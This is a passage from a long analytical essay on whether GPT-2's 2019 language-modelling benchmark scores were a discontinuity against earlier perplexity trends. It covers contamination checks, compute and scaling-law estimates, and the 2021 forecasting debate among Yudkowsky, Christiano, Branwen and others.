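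*Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (Melis, 2022) improved the design further with small changes to the memory cell and a new training objective. Its Penn Treebank score of 42.9 came almost four years after GPT-2's release and was still 7 points worse than GPT-2's.

A forecaster in early 2019 who knew the true previous record would have expected benchmark-only models to reach 35.76 on these dates:

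| Rate window | Perplexity | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to May 2018 | August 2019 | March 2020 |
| November 2017 to May 2018 | July 2022 | February 2023 |

All four forecasts were too optimistic. The trend from 2014, extended to November 2022 on log loss, predicts a perplexity of about 25. If benchmark-only models had kept improving at their actual pace from May 2018 to November 2022, they would have reached GPT-2's score in 2032 or 2033.

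A one-year discontinuity on Penn Treebank therefore means only that a forecaster would have expected GPT-2's score about a year later. The estimates of 7.6 and 8.8 years used the wrong previous record but turned out closer to what happened, partly by luck, since they were based on so little data.

Some of the later slowdown was probably due to neglect. Melis writes that work on recurrent networks had declined as researchers turned their attention to Transformers, and he set out to give recurrent networks the resources they had been missing. If as many groups had kept competing on Penn Treebank as in 2017, the record might have fallen faster. Still, Melis found that recurrent networks and Transformers performed about equally well, and concluded that learning efficiently from little data would take bigger changes than those he had made.

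On WikiText-103, models trained only on the benchmark's own text overtook GPT-2 two months after its release. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, April 2019) took the published Transformer-XL and kept updating its weights during the test. This lowered its perplexity from 18.1 to 16.4, compared with GPT-2's 17.48. Transformer-XL and dynamic evaluation both existed before GPT-2. On a benchmark with a hundred million words of training text, a forecast that the field would soon match GPT-2 would have been correct.

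### How long GPT-2 led models with outside text

The first apparent challenger to GPT-2 on Penn Treebank was BERT-Large-CAS, which Wang and colleagues posted in April 2019. They started from BERT, a Google Transformer trained to fill in missing words, and adapted it to predict the next word. They used an automatic search to choose which layers to leave unchanged and where to add LSTM layers. The resulting model scored a perplexity of 31.34, and OpenCodePapers ranks it above GPT-2, which scored 35.76.

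The ranking is almost certainly wrong, because Wang and colleagues' score of 31.34 is a perplexity per sub-word piece, while GPT-2's 35.76 is per word. Wang and colleagues say in one footnote that word-level and sub-word scores aren't comparable. In the next footnote, they call the comparison with GPT-2 fair because GPT-2 also uses sub-word pieces, but OpenAI had already converted GPT-2's scores to perplexity per word.

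Their own results show how much this matters. Yang and colleagues' LSTM scored 54.44 on Penn Treebank with a vocabulary of whole words. When Wang and colleagues retrained the design with GPT's list of pieces it scored 44.92, and with BERT's list it scored 38.04. If the network predicted the text equally well with words and with BERT's pieces, the scores imply about 1.10 pieces per word:

pieces per word = ln 54.44 ÷ ln 38.04 = 1.10

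BERT-Large-CAS, perplexity per word = 31.34^1.10 ≈ 44

BERT-Large-CAS's estimated score is 8 points worse than GPT-2's. The estimate is rough, but the model would beat GPT-2 only if words averaged fewer than 1.04 pieces each. On the WikiText benchmarks, its per-piece scores of 34.11 and 20.42 were already worse than GPT-2's, even though BERT's training text included Wikipedia.

GPT-2's Penn Treebank record therefore probably lasted until May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, reports a zero-shot perplexity of 20.50. This score lowered the record log loss by 0.556, more than twice as much as GPT-2's had. At the rate of progress from September 2014 to May 2018, the record would not have reached 20.50 until early 2024.

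GPT-3 also lowered the LAMBADA perplexity from 8.63 to 3.00 and raised accuracy to 76.2%. OpenAI then replaced GPT-2's stop-word filter with solved fill-in-the-blank examples before each question, which let the model infer that the answer was a single last word. Accuracy rose to 86.4%, about the same as the 86 out of 100 that one member of Chu's team had guessed correctly. With only one example, however, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.5%.

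Other models had already passed GPT-2's accuracy on LAMBADA. The largest model in *Megatron-LM* scored 66.51%, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from 2020, reached 68.0%. The *Megatron-LM* model also had a perplexity of 10.81 on WikiText-103. The paper first appeared in September 2019, but the version with these scores mentions Turing-NLG, so the scores may come from a later revision.

| Benchmark | First better score found | Date | Length of GPT-2's lead |
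|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 16.4 | April 2019 | 2 months |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 66.51% | September 2019 to early 2020 | 7 to 12 months |
| Penn Treebank | 20.50 | May 2020 | 15 months |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 3.00 | May 2020 | 15 months |
| WikiText-2 | 15.17 | October 2021 | 32 months |

The WikiText-2 record lasted longest mainly because researchers weren't reporting strong models' scores on it. OpenAI didn't report GPT-3's score because the model's training text contained the test articles. The perplexity of 15.17 from fine-tuning may also be per subword token, in which case it would be about 20 per word and would not have beaten GPT-2. On the same articles in their WikiText-103 form, GPT-2 lost its lead within two months.

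These leads are short compared with the time that models trained only on the benchmark needed to catch up on Penn Treebank. Other groups caught up in about a year once they also used large amounts of outside text. But the lead over rivals is a different measure from a discontinuity, because GPT-2 may have led others to build similar models.

Zero-shot models of similar size can score very differently depending on the outside text they were trained on. The smallest model in *Megatron-LM*, with 355 million parameters, scored 19.31 on WikiText-103, while the GPT-2 with 345 million scored 26.37. The Megatron model was trained on 174 gigabytes of text, compared with the 40 gigabytes in GPT-2's WebText.

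### Did GPT-2 gain most where training text was scarce?

Radford and colleagues note that GPT-2 improved most on small datasets, such as Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and on tests of long-range context, such as LAMBADA. If GPT-2 leads models trained only on a benchmark's own text because that text is scarce, its lead should shrink on benchmarks with more training text and disappear on the largest one.

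The One Billion Word Benchmark has the most training text of the eight, and GPT-2 did badly on it, with a perplexity of 42.16 against Transformer-XL's record of 21.8. Every model NLP-progress lists for this benchmark did better than GPT-2, including an LSTM with only 35 million parameters, which scored 39.4. The best single model in February 2016 had scored 30.0, which gives:

previous rate = (30.0 − 21.8) ÷ 2.92 = 2.81 points a year

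GPT-2's advance = 21.8 − 42.16 = −20.36 points

discontinuity size = −20.36 ÷ 2.81 − 0.10 = −7.4 years

On log loss, GPT-2 was 6.1 years behind the trend. It would be 23 to 31 years behind if measured from a 2016 combination of ten models, which had already reached a perplexity of 23.7. When earlier progress was slow, both leads and deficits come out larger in years.

Two further benchmarks, enwik8 and text8, come from the same 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, of which 90 million characters are for training. GPT-2 improved the record on enwik8 from 0.99 to 0.93 bits per byte and on text8 from 1.08 to 0.98 bits per character. Assuming 5.1 characters per word, as on WikiText-2, these gains convert roughly into log loss per word:

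| Benchmark | Words of training text | GPT-2's reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 0.26 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 0.76 |
| text8 | about 18 million | about 0.35 |
| enwik8 | about 18 million | about 0.21 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 0.05 |
| LAMBADA | 203 million | 2.77 |
| One Billion Word | about 800 million | −0.66 |

The four benchmarks made from Wikipedia fit the explanation well. GPT-2's gain shrinks steadily as the training text grows from 2 million words to 103 million. Later models trained only on the benchmark's own text also came close to GPT-2 on enwik8, where Melis reached 0.935. On text8, Krause and colleagues had the best later score, 1.038, which was still well behind GPT-2.

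Penn Treebank has the least training text but not the largest gain, probably because it has no capital letters, punctuation or numbers, which makes it the least like the web pages GPT-2 learned from. The smallest GPT-2 beat the record on WikiText-2 by almost 10 perplexity points but fell short of the record on Penn Treebank by almost 20.

LAMBADA may be a weaker exception than it looks. It has plenty of training text and showed by far the largest gain, but the earlier scores came from only a few attempts. In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) trained Transformers with 115 million parameters on LAMBADA's own novels. These predicted between 30.6% and 32.5% of the last words correctly, compared with 19% for the Universal Transformer in 2018. The smallest GPT-2 is almost the same size, and the forum user who tested it, apparently without a stop-word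 filter, got 32.6%. At this size, training on web text seems to have given GPT-2 little or no advantage over training on 203 million words of fiction. The full-size GPT-2 did much better, at 52.66%.

Sun and Iyyer's LAMBADA perplexities of about 42 shouldn't be compared with GPT-2's 8.63, because Sun and Iyyer's figures probably cover all the words in the passages. One of their networks had a perplexity of 44.5 but an accuracy of only 0.4%, which would be very unlikely if both were measured on just the last words.

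Radford and colleagues attribute GPT-2's One Billion Word result to both the benchmark's large training set and its shuffled sentences, and the two effects can't be separated using this result alone. The comparison between the two WikiText benchmarks is better evidence for the effect of training text. Scarce training text therefore explains much of GPT-2's lead over models trained only on the benchmarks, but formatting and context matter too.

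### Was the test text in GPT-2's training data?

The millions of web pages used to train the model might have included some of the test material. To check, Radford and colleagues reduced WebText to lower-case words without punctuation and stored every eight-word sequence in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A lookup always finds a stored sequence, and they limited the rate of false matches to at most one in a hundred million. They then looked up every eight-word sequence from the test texts, and repeated the check against each benchmark's own training text.

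On average, 3.2% of test sequences appeared in WebText, GPT-2's training data, and 5.9% appeared in the benchmark's own training text. The models GPT-2 was compared with had therefore usually trained on more of the test text than GPT-2 had.

As a stress test, suppose that all the overlap came from long copied passages, and that each model had memorized them perfectly. Removing those passages would raise the scores as follows:

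| Benchmark | Overlap with WebText | Overlap with own training text | GPT-2 without it | Previous record without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% | 36.9 | 51.5 |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% | 19.2 | 40.1 |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% | 18.8 | 24.5 |
| One Billion Word | 3.75% | 13.19% | 48.8 | 34.8 |

None of the four verdicts changes. The true effect is probably much smaller, since many of the matches were common phrases.

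The published percentages may be slightly too low for the benchmarks with placeholders, because a placeholder prevents a match with the original sentence. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same test articles, but 1.63% of the eight-word sequences in WikiText-2 match WebText, compared with 2.42% in WikiText-103. If about one word in twenty in WikiText-2 is a placeholder, only about two-thirds of its eight-word sequences contain none. That would reduce 2.42% to about 1.61%, almost exactly the published figure for WikiText-2.

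LAMBADA passages overlapped with GPT-2's training data by 1.2% on average. GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 points better on passages with more than 15% overlap, but only about one passage in 200 had significant overlap. Excluding every passage with any overlap raised perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Overlap between the test and training text was a greater problem for later models. OpenAI left out five of GPT-2's benchmarks when it tested GPT-3, because all the Wikipedia tests and much of One Billion Word were in the training text. It kept Penn Treebank, which is older than the modern internet. A significant minority of LAMBADA was also in GPT-3's training text, partly because of a bug in the filter meant to remove it. OpenAI's analysis suggested that this had a negligible effect on the score.

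*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, raises a related concern about LAMBADA. Early in training, the developers noticed that their model scored well below others on this test. They point out that LAMBADA's passages come from a widely used collection of books, so training on that collection might inflate a model's score. This is less of a problem for GPT-2 because OpenAI built WebText from web links and found little of LAMBADA in it.

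## Whether more computing power explains the advance

GPT-2 took much more computing power to train than the models it beat, because it was large and was trained on a lot of text. The estimates in years don't show whether its scores were surprising for a model of its size. GPT-2 could have been years ahead of the trend and still have done no better than its size predicts, if OpenAI built a large model sooner than others would have.

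### Separating scale from better methods

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much progress came from scale and how much from better methods. They collected scores for more than 400 models on Penn Treebank and the two WikiText benchmarks. About 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, were documented in enough detail to use.

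The team started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's log loss from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text it was trained on, D. They then added the calendar year, so that a newer model should score better than an older one with the same N and D. With their fitted values, the formula is:

log loss = A ÷ N^0.068 × e^(−0.004 × years) + B ÷ D^0.040 × e^(−0.036 × years)

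A and B are constants that depend on the benchmark. The terms with years represent all improvements in methods and in the quality of training text, which the formula doesn't separate.

According to this formula, a year of better methods has the same effect as using 6% more parameters and 2.46 times as much text. Training requires computing power roughly proportional to parameters times text, so a year of better methods has the same effect as 2.6 times as much computing power. The computing power needed for a given score therefore halves about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula many times on resampled data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months.

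Ho and colleagues' main estimate is a halving about every 8 months. The March 2024 version of their paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year keeps the 8-month estimate but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The later interval is wider, even though a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one, so they had become much less certain.

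Ho and colleagues checked this more directly by looking at later models that roughly matched GPT-2's score, and found that the computing power required had halved every 5.9 months. For models that roughly matched Megatron-LM, it had halved every 14.9 months. The two ranges of scores overlap, so the gap between these figures shows how noisy the data are.

They also estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%, or log loss by about 0.105. Before GPT-2, the record log loss on WikiText-103 was falling by 0.346 a year, so less than a third of that progress would have come from methods. The rest came largely from scale, so GPT-2's result there is compared with a trend that already included rapid scaling. On Penn Treebank, where the training text never changed, log loss fell by 0.142 a year up to the true record of May 2018, much closer to the rate for methods alone. GPT-2's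 lead on that benchmark therefore compares a jump in scale with a trend that came mostly from better methods.

### What the scaling law predicts for GPT-2

Ho and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one model to another. They changed the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged how much each one lowered the predicted perplexity. The table gives their results for GPT-2 compared with two earlier models. The 2018 Transformer is Baevski and Auli's.

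| Compared with | Version of the paper | More parameters | More text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Transformer | March 2024 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |
| 2018 Transformer | NeurIPS | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| 2016 LSTM | March 2024 | 65.8% | 21.2% | 13.0% |
| 2016 LSTM | NeurIPS | 72.1% | 16.1% | 12.1% |

Scale therefore accounts for about 95% of the predicted gain over the 2018 Transformer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula estimates improvements in methods only from the date. Baevski and Auli posted their paper less than five months before GPT-2's release, so the formula would assign methods a small share regardless of what OpenAI had invented in the meantime.

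A better test is to compare GPT-2's actual scores with what the formula predicts. The following is a new calculation from the published exponents. GPT-2 had 6.0 times as many parameters as Transformer-XL, the previous record holder on WikiText-103, and about 87 times as much training text. (WebText was never released, but *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts OpenWebText, a public imitation, at about 9 billion sub-word pieces.) Including the month between the two models, the formula's terms shrink as follows:

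parameter term: 6.0^(−0.068) × e^(−0.0004) = 0.885

text term: 87^(−0.040) × e^(−0.0036) = 0.833

Log loss is the sum of the two terms, so it has to fall to between 0.833 and 0.885 times its earlier value. Transformer-XL's log loss was 2.907, so the predicted log loss for GPT-2 is between 2.42 and 2.57, which corresponds to a perplexity of 11.3 to 13.1. GPT-2's actual perplexity was higher, at 17.48.

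The next table repeats the calculation for the other two benchmarks in the data. The starting scores are for models with fixed weights, because Ho and colleagues left out models that use a cache. The fifth column uses the low end of the 95% interval for both scale exponents, which reduces the estimated benefit of scale.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Its perplexity | Predicted for GPT-2 | Predicted with low exponents | GPT-2's score |
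|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 | 11.3 to 13.1 | 13.6 to 14.6 | 17.48 |
| WikiText-2 | FRAGE | 59.73 | 17.9 to 23.5 | 27.8 to 31.3 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 14.2 to 20.7 | 22.3 to 28.1 | 35.76 |

On WikiText-2, where GPT-2 came out 11 or 16 years ahead of the recent trend, it did about as well as the formula predicts, so scale alone may be enough to explain the advance. With the low exponents, though, GPT-2 would be well ahead of the prediction. On the other two benchmarks, it did worse than predicted whichever exponents are used.

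GPT-2's training text probably explains the shortfall on WikiText-103. Ho and colleagues say GPT-2's WikiText scores suffered because it hadn't trained on Wikipedia. They cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter imitation of GPT-3, where adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training text lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. That is a fall of 0.39 in log loss, similar to the 0.29 to 0.44 by which GPT-2 fell short of the main prediction. The missing capitals, punctuation and numbers in Penn Treebank are a likely reason for the shortfall there.

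The predictions may also be too optimistic, because each starts from one of the best models of its size, which tend to score better than an average curve predicts. Ho and colleagues caution that their parameter estimates are only somewhat illustrative as a guide to scaling. They also fitted the curve to data up to 2023, including GPT-2 itself, so nobody could have used it as a forecast in February 2019.

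### How much computing power did GPT-2 use?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a note from January 2026 that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 an hour for each chip, that comes to about $43,000. The number of arithmetic operations depends on how fast the chips actually ran. If each one sustained 20 to 60 trillion operations a second, a reasonable guess for that generation, the total was:

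32 × 168 × 3,600 seconds × 20 to 60 trillion = 3.9 × 10²⁰ to 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

As a check on the total, one pass over WebText would take about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, at about six operations per parameter for each token. The total would therefore cover between five and fourteen passes, which is plausible.

For Transformer-XL, one pass over WikiText-103 takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Models trained on a small text go through many passes, and the number of passes is the main uncertainty. Between 50 and 500 passes would take 8 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. On that estimate, GPT-2 used between 5 and 150 times as much computing power as Transformer-XL, whose WikiText-103 record it broke after five weeks.

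Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models had been doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, a factor of 5 to 150 equals 1.2 to 3.6 years of growth. GPT-2 had over ten times the parameters and training data of GPT, OpenAI's earlier model, so each pass over the data took over a hundred times as many operations. That equals about 3.3 years of growth, though OpenAI had released GPT only eight months earlier. The figure is lower if GPT made more passes over its smaller dataset than GPT-2 made over its own.

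Computing power therefore probably jumped by roughly one to three years of normal growth. Ho and colleagues also describe a sharp increase around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier rate, although they call their chart of this stylized. A ten-year jump would have required about a million times as much computing power as the previous leader used.

The increase in computing power was small in dollar terms. Even if failed runs and smaller experiments brought the total cost to several times the $43,000, other large companies could have paid for a model like GPT-2, but they had no reason to expect that it would be worth building.

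### Does an advance count if more resources paid for it?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, discussed this question in the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*. The post's author had raised the estimated chance of a large and robust discontinuity in AI to about 30%, partly because GPT-3 was "maybe a discontinuity for language models".

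Shah objected to the remark about GPT-3. OpenAI had found a scaling law for language models, built a larger model to see whether the law still held, and found that it did. Shah thought this was close to a textbook case of continuous progress, as measured by perplexity. A commenter replied that what mattered was how far GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity and how long it took to train, not what the researchers believed.

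Shah admitted not knowing the exact numbers, but argued that when a lab spends more to move along a predicted curve, any discontinuity comes from the spending. Shah considered this quite different from a technological discontinuity, because one can model spending and see that a jump is unlikely. Shah also predicted that GPT-3 was not a discontinuity in perplexity, since spending had not jumped. Shah said spending on language models might have jumped earlier, in 2018 or 2019, but guessed that it had not.

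Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he remembered, several of the discontinuities AI Impacts found had come from jumps in investment. He also thought that a well-known forecast of advanced AI had mostly assumed, without argument, that there would be no such jump. He added that GPT-3 could have been continuous in perplexity but discontinuous in some more important ability, though he doubted this. He thought GPT-3 continued a trend set by the earlier GPT models, including the trend in resources.

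Shah replied that he had never denied that jumps in investment could cause discontinuities, and was saying only that people should distinguish the two kinds. He gave the example of a trillion-dollar AI project, mentioned earlier, in this exchange. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction and said he had misread Shah.

Their disagreement was therefore smaller than it first appeared. AI Impacts' formula uses only scores and dates, so it counts an advance regardless of its cause, and GPT-2's leads in years would be the same even if scale explained all of them. Shah's distinction matters for interpreting those leads. Anyone who knows the budgets can foresee a jump that comes from spending, whereas a new idea could produce another jump without warning.

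Knowing OpenAI's budget probably would not have been enough to predict GPT-2's scores. OpenAI published its scaling law in 2020, so even an outsider who knew the budget in early 2019 would have had no published curve for converting it into a perplexity. GPT-2's scores were therefore harder to foresee than GPT-3's, even if money and text produced both.

Shah's prediction about GPT-3 was correct on Penn Treebank. Measured against the rate of progress from September 2014 to GPT-2, GPT-3's score of 20.50 was 0.3 years ahead of the trend on perplexity and 1.9 years ahead on log loss. His guess that spending did not jump in 2018 or 2019 is right by the ten-year standard, but the estimates above suggest a jump too small to meet it.

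### What later estimates change

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Shah co-wrote, estimates much faster recent progress in methods than Ho and colleagues do. The paper estimates how capabilities grow with computing power within three families of Llama models, which Meta trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes. It attributes the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, compared with nearly threefold for Ho and colleagues, but the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

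Applying these rates to 2019 makes little difference to the result. In the four and a half months between Baevski and Auli's Transformer and GPT-2, better methods would have cut the required computing power by a factor of 1.5 at Ho and colleagues' rate and 2 at the newer central rate. Even the fiftyfold rate gives a factor of 4.4, slightly less than the lowest estimate of GPT-2's advantage over Transformer-XL. An average rate can't rule out that GPT-2's methods were unusually good for their date, but the prediction test shows no sign of this on two of the three benchmarks.

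All these rates depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, which is probably wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test it. In 2022, for example, researchers found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. According to Ho and colleagues, this would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, but by a factor of 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

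The Transformer, too, may help mainly in large models. Ho and colleagues estimate that, for the largest models of 2024, switching to it was worth about as much as 7 times more computing power, with an interval of 3 to 46. At the tiny scale of Penn Treebank, Melis found no clear advantage over recurrent networks. If the Transformer does help mainly in large models, splitting GPT-2's lead between scale and methods is somewhat artificial, since OpenAI needed both.

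*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports experiments in which researchers trained small models using combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText as the baseline. At the largest amount of computing they tried, 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together the gains came to a factor of 1.57 a year, far below the other estimates. The researchers think this is partly because many improvements help only at larger scales. They also measured scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, instead of perplexity.

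This matters for GPT-2 because OpenAI chose its text with some care. The Pile, a later and larger collection built more for variety than through filtering, did much worse than OpenWebText in these experiments. Some of the improvement that Ho and colleagues' formula attributes to more text may therefore have come from Reddit users' choices of pages worth reading. However, the experiments used at most about a fortieth of GPT-2's computing power, and the researchers who ran them expect careful selection to matter less for larger models.

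In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. Training took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73. In his note, he calls this a 600-fold fall in training cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The CORE result doesn't show that the new model would match GPT-2's perplexities.

The fall in cost can be broken down from his figures:

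chip-hours: 5,376 ÷ 24.3 = 221 times fewer

price per chip-hour: $8 ÷ $3 = 2.7 times lower

An H100 also does far more work in an hour than a TPU v3. On the rough assumption that it does eight times as much, the number of operations fell about 28-fold, or 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.57 from the small experiments. At Ho and colleagues' rate, better methods alone would have cut the number more than a thousandfold, though a halving time near the top of their revised interval would fit the 28-fold fall.

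The interpretation of such figures is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author doubts claims that efficiency improves exponentially, uses Karpathy's project to check them. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, cites a more than tenfold saving on one common-sense test between families of published models. Training could also become faster through better use of the chips, with no reduction in operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examined this possibility in record attempts at training a small GPT-2-style model quickly. It used AI systems to estimate the operations in each run and found that most of the time savings came from fewer operations.

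If the 28-fold figure is about right, a lab with the methods and text of 2026 could have trained a model of GPT-2's general ability on 2019 chips for roughly $1,600. Those methods and that better-filtered text took several more years of research to develop, and OpenAI made up for their absence with a large training run.

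## What years of perplexity progress say about ability

Over the longer rate windows, GPT-2 was rarely more than about three years ahead of trend, and on WikiText-103 it was on trend. Many people who read its output in February 2019 were still astonished. This can make sense if perplexity misses much of what astonished them.

### How people reacted in 2019

OpenAI's announcement listed the benchmark records alongside abilities that perplexity doesn't measure directly. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do some rudimentary translation, summarization and question answering, all without training for those tasks. The writing attracted the most attention. On release day, the researcher Ryan Lowe tweeted about an entire news article that GPT-2 had made up from two sentences about English-speaking unicorns, a sample he feared would get buried in the paper. KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer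 Architecture* (2019) reprints the tweet.

A day later, however, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics in the field had mostly reacted negatively, with many saying the model was nothing special. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before. But he wrote, without mentioning any benchmark scores, that every layperson he had talked to was amazed and that he thought OpenAI had demonstrated something "fundamentally qualitatively different" from earlier work.

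Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, also judged GPT-2 by its writing. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he called the samples "a cut above" those of any other language model he had seen. He noticed that the unicorns have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next, and that a prompt about talking unicorns makes nonsense harder to spot. Zhang wasn't convinced that GPT-2 was better than publicly available models. OpenAI had not fine-tuned it, so nobody could compare it directly with those models on tasks such as summarization.

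Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient with an essay that did discuss perplexity, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He kept seeing the claim online that GPT-2 was not much better than existing models, and he answered it by citing the model's records on LAMBADA and WikiText-103. He granted that most critics in the field instead argued that the design was familiar and that most of the gain came from data and computing power. He thought this was fair, but saw value in finding out what a familiar design could do with more resources.

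Of Zelikman's two examples, the gain on WikiText-103 equals about a month of earlier progress, and the gain on LAMBADA can't be reliably converted to years because there is almost no earlier trend to compare it with. He also inferred from the better scores that GPT-2 was better at writing long texts. The connection between scores and abilities became the subject of a longer argument two years later.

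### The 2021 argument over GPT-3

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published a long conversation about whether advanced AI would arrive suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could destroy humanity, thought it could well be sudden. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected measurable progress to stay fairly smooth. The comments turned to language models, mostly GPT-3.

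Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a graph of Penn Treebank records ending with GPT-3. He concluded that GPT-3 was a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one", since ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years. That fits the 1.9 years calculated earlier on log loss. Barnett also suggested that people were impressed because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he took back the word "marketing".

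The writer Gwern Branwen objected to the whole approach, arguing that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank because nobody knew which abilities would appear at which score. He saw no obvious reason why a model would be useful at 0.80 bits per character (another form of log loss), largely useless at 0.90 and a toy at 0.95. He imagined asking a forecaster with a graph of perplexity at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, or when models would solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The forecaster could only offer to extend the graph's line. Branwen had made a similar point in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, writing that nothing in the model's scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would lead anyone to expect such funny and creative output.

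Branwen also argued that a trend continues only if someone keeps finding new methods. He saw progress as a series of S-curves, each of which levels off. Go programs based on an older search technique had stalled, so it would be wrong to dismiss AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion-beating program, as a continuation of their trend. He accused AI Impacts of treating deep learning as unimportant because ImageNet results followed a trend line, and called this "sheer numerology". AI Impacts had found only that AlexNet's error rate was not ten years ahead of trend. But Branwen was right that a result can be on trend and still matter a great deal.

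Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the study of algorithmic progress discussed in the previous section, asked why Branwen was happy to draw straight lines against computing power but not against time. The question was reasonable, because in *The Scaling Hypothesis* Branwen himself uses graphs to predict that models would beat many benchmarks, including a set of Winograd-style puzzles, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. His complaint is easier to defend if it is about using perplexity to forecast other things rather than about extrapolation in general.

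Yudkowsky sided with Branwen. He wrote that GPT-2 was "shocking" and that GPT-3 added to the shock, but he didn't know how to discuss that with someone who thinks perplexity falls smoothly. He compared citing the smooth trend to answering a question about when humans will land on the moon by saying that brain sizes are still on trend. He thought a smooth curve would help only if we knew where the milestones were on it, which would require having watched the same history on other planets. He admitted that such milestones are hard to name in advance, which makes them hard to bet on.

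Christiano defended measurement in general more than perplexity in particular. He offered to forecast revenue, the jobs AI does or any existing benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to suggest another measure if those were wrong. He said he would be skeptical if Yudkowsky couldn't. He pointed out that researchers usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about. He also thought people were right to be surprised by how capable large language models were. But what interested him about GPT-3 was that the trends had continued when pessimists expected them to break, so someone who extended them would have made better predictions than the pessimists.

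Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised by GPT-2 and GPT-3 afterward isn't enough. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, for clearly predicting them.

Barnett replied that he was only claiming that GPT-3's score was predictable, and that he enjoyed its writing as much as anyone. He expected most abilities to improve steadily as perplexity fell, with a few exceptions such as arithmetic. As evidence, he cited a Google chatbot paper in which perplexity had a nearly linear relationship with people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were. He found it a little suspicious that perplexity, which improved smoothly, was easy to measure, while the abilities that supposedly jumped were not. He asked for evidence that these abilities had jumped compared with earlier years.

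Edouard Harris, another commenter, answered that arithmetic is easy to measure. Ability at a task may follow a continuous curve, but labs make their models larger in big steps, and a single step can carry a model halfway up the steep part of the curve. Harris thought this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. He also found it telling that nobody seemed to have predicted abilities from scale, given how valuable such predictions would be.

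A commenter called Vaniver pointed out that nobody knew what perplexity a language model had to reach on Penn Treebank to be worth paying for. In Go, forecasters can mark the level of human professionals on a graph of programs' ratings and estimate when programs will start winning. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so the first sale isn't much of a discontinuity. AI Impacts excludes first increases from zero for much the same reason. But this doesn't help forecasters predict when the first sale will happen.

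Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a measurable milestone to disagree about, though it was unrelated to perplexity. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favor, but both had thought it unlikely, and Christiano had said it was hard to derive a forecast from a trend line so early.

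### How a smooth trend can produce a sudden ability

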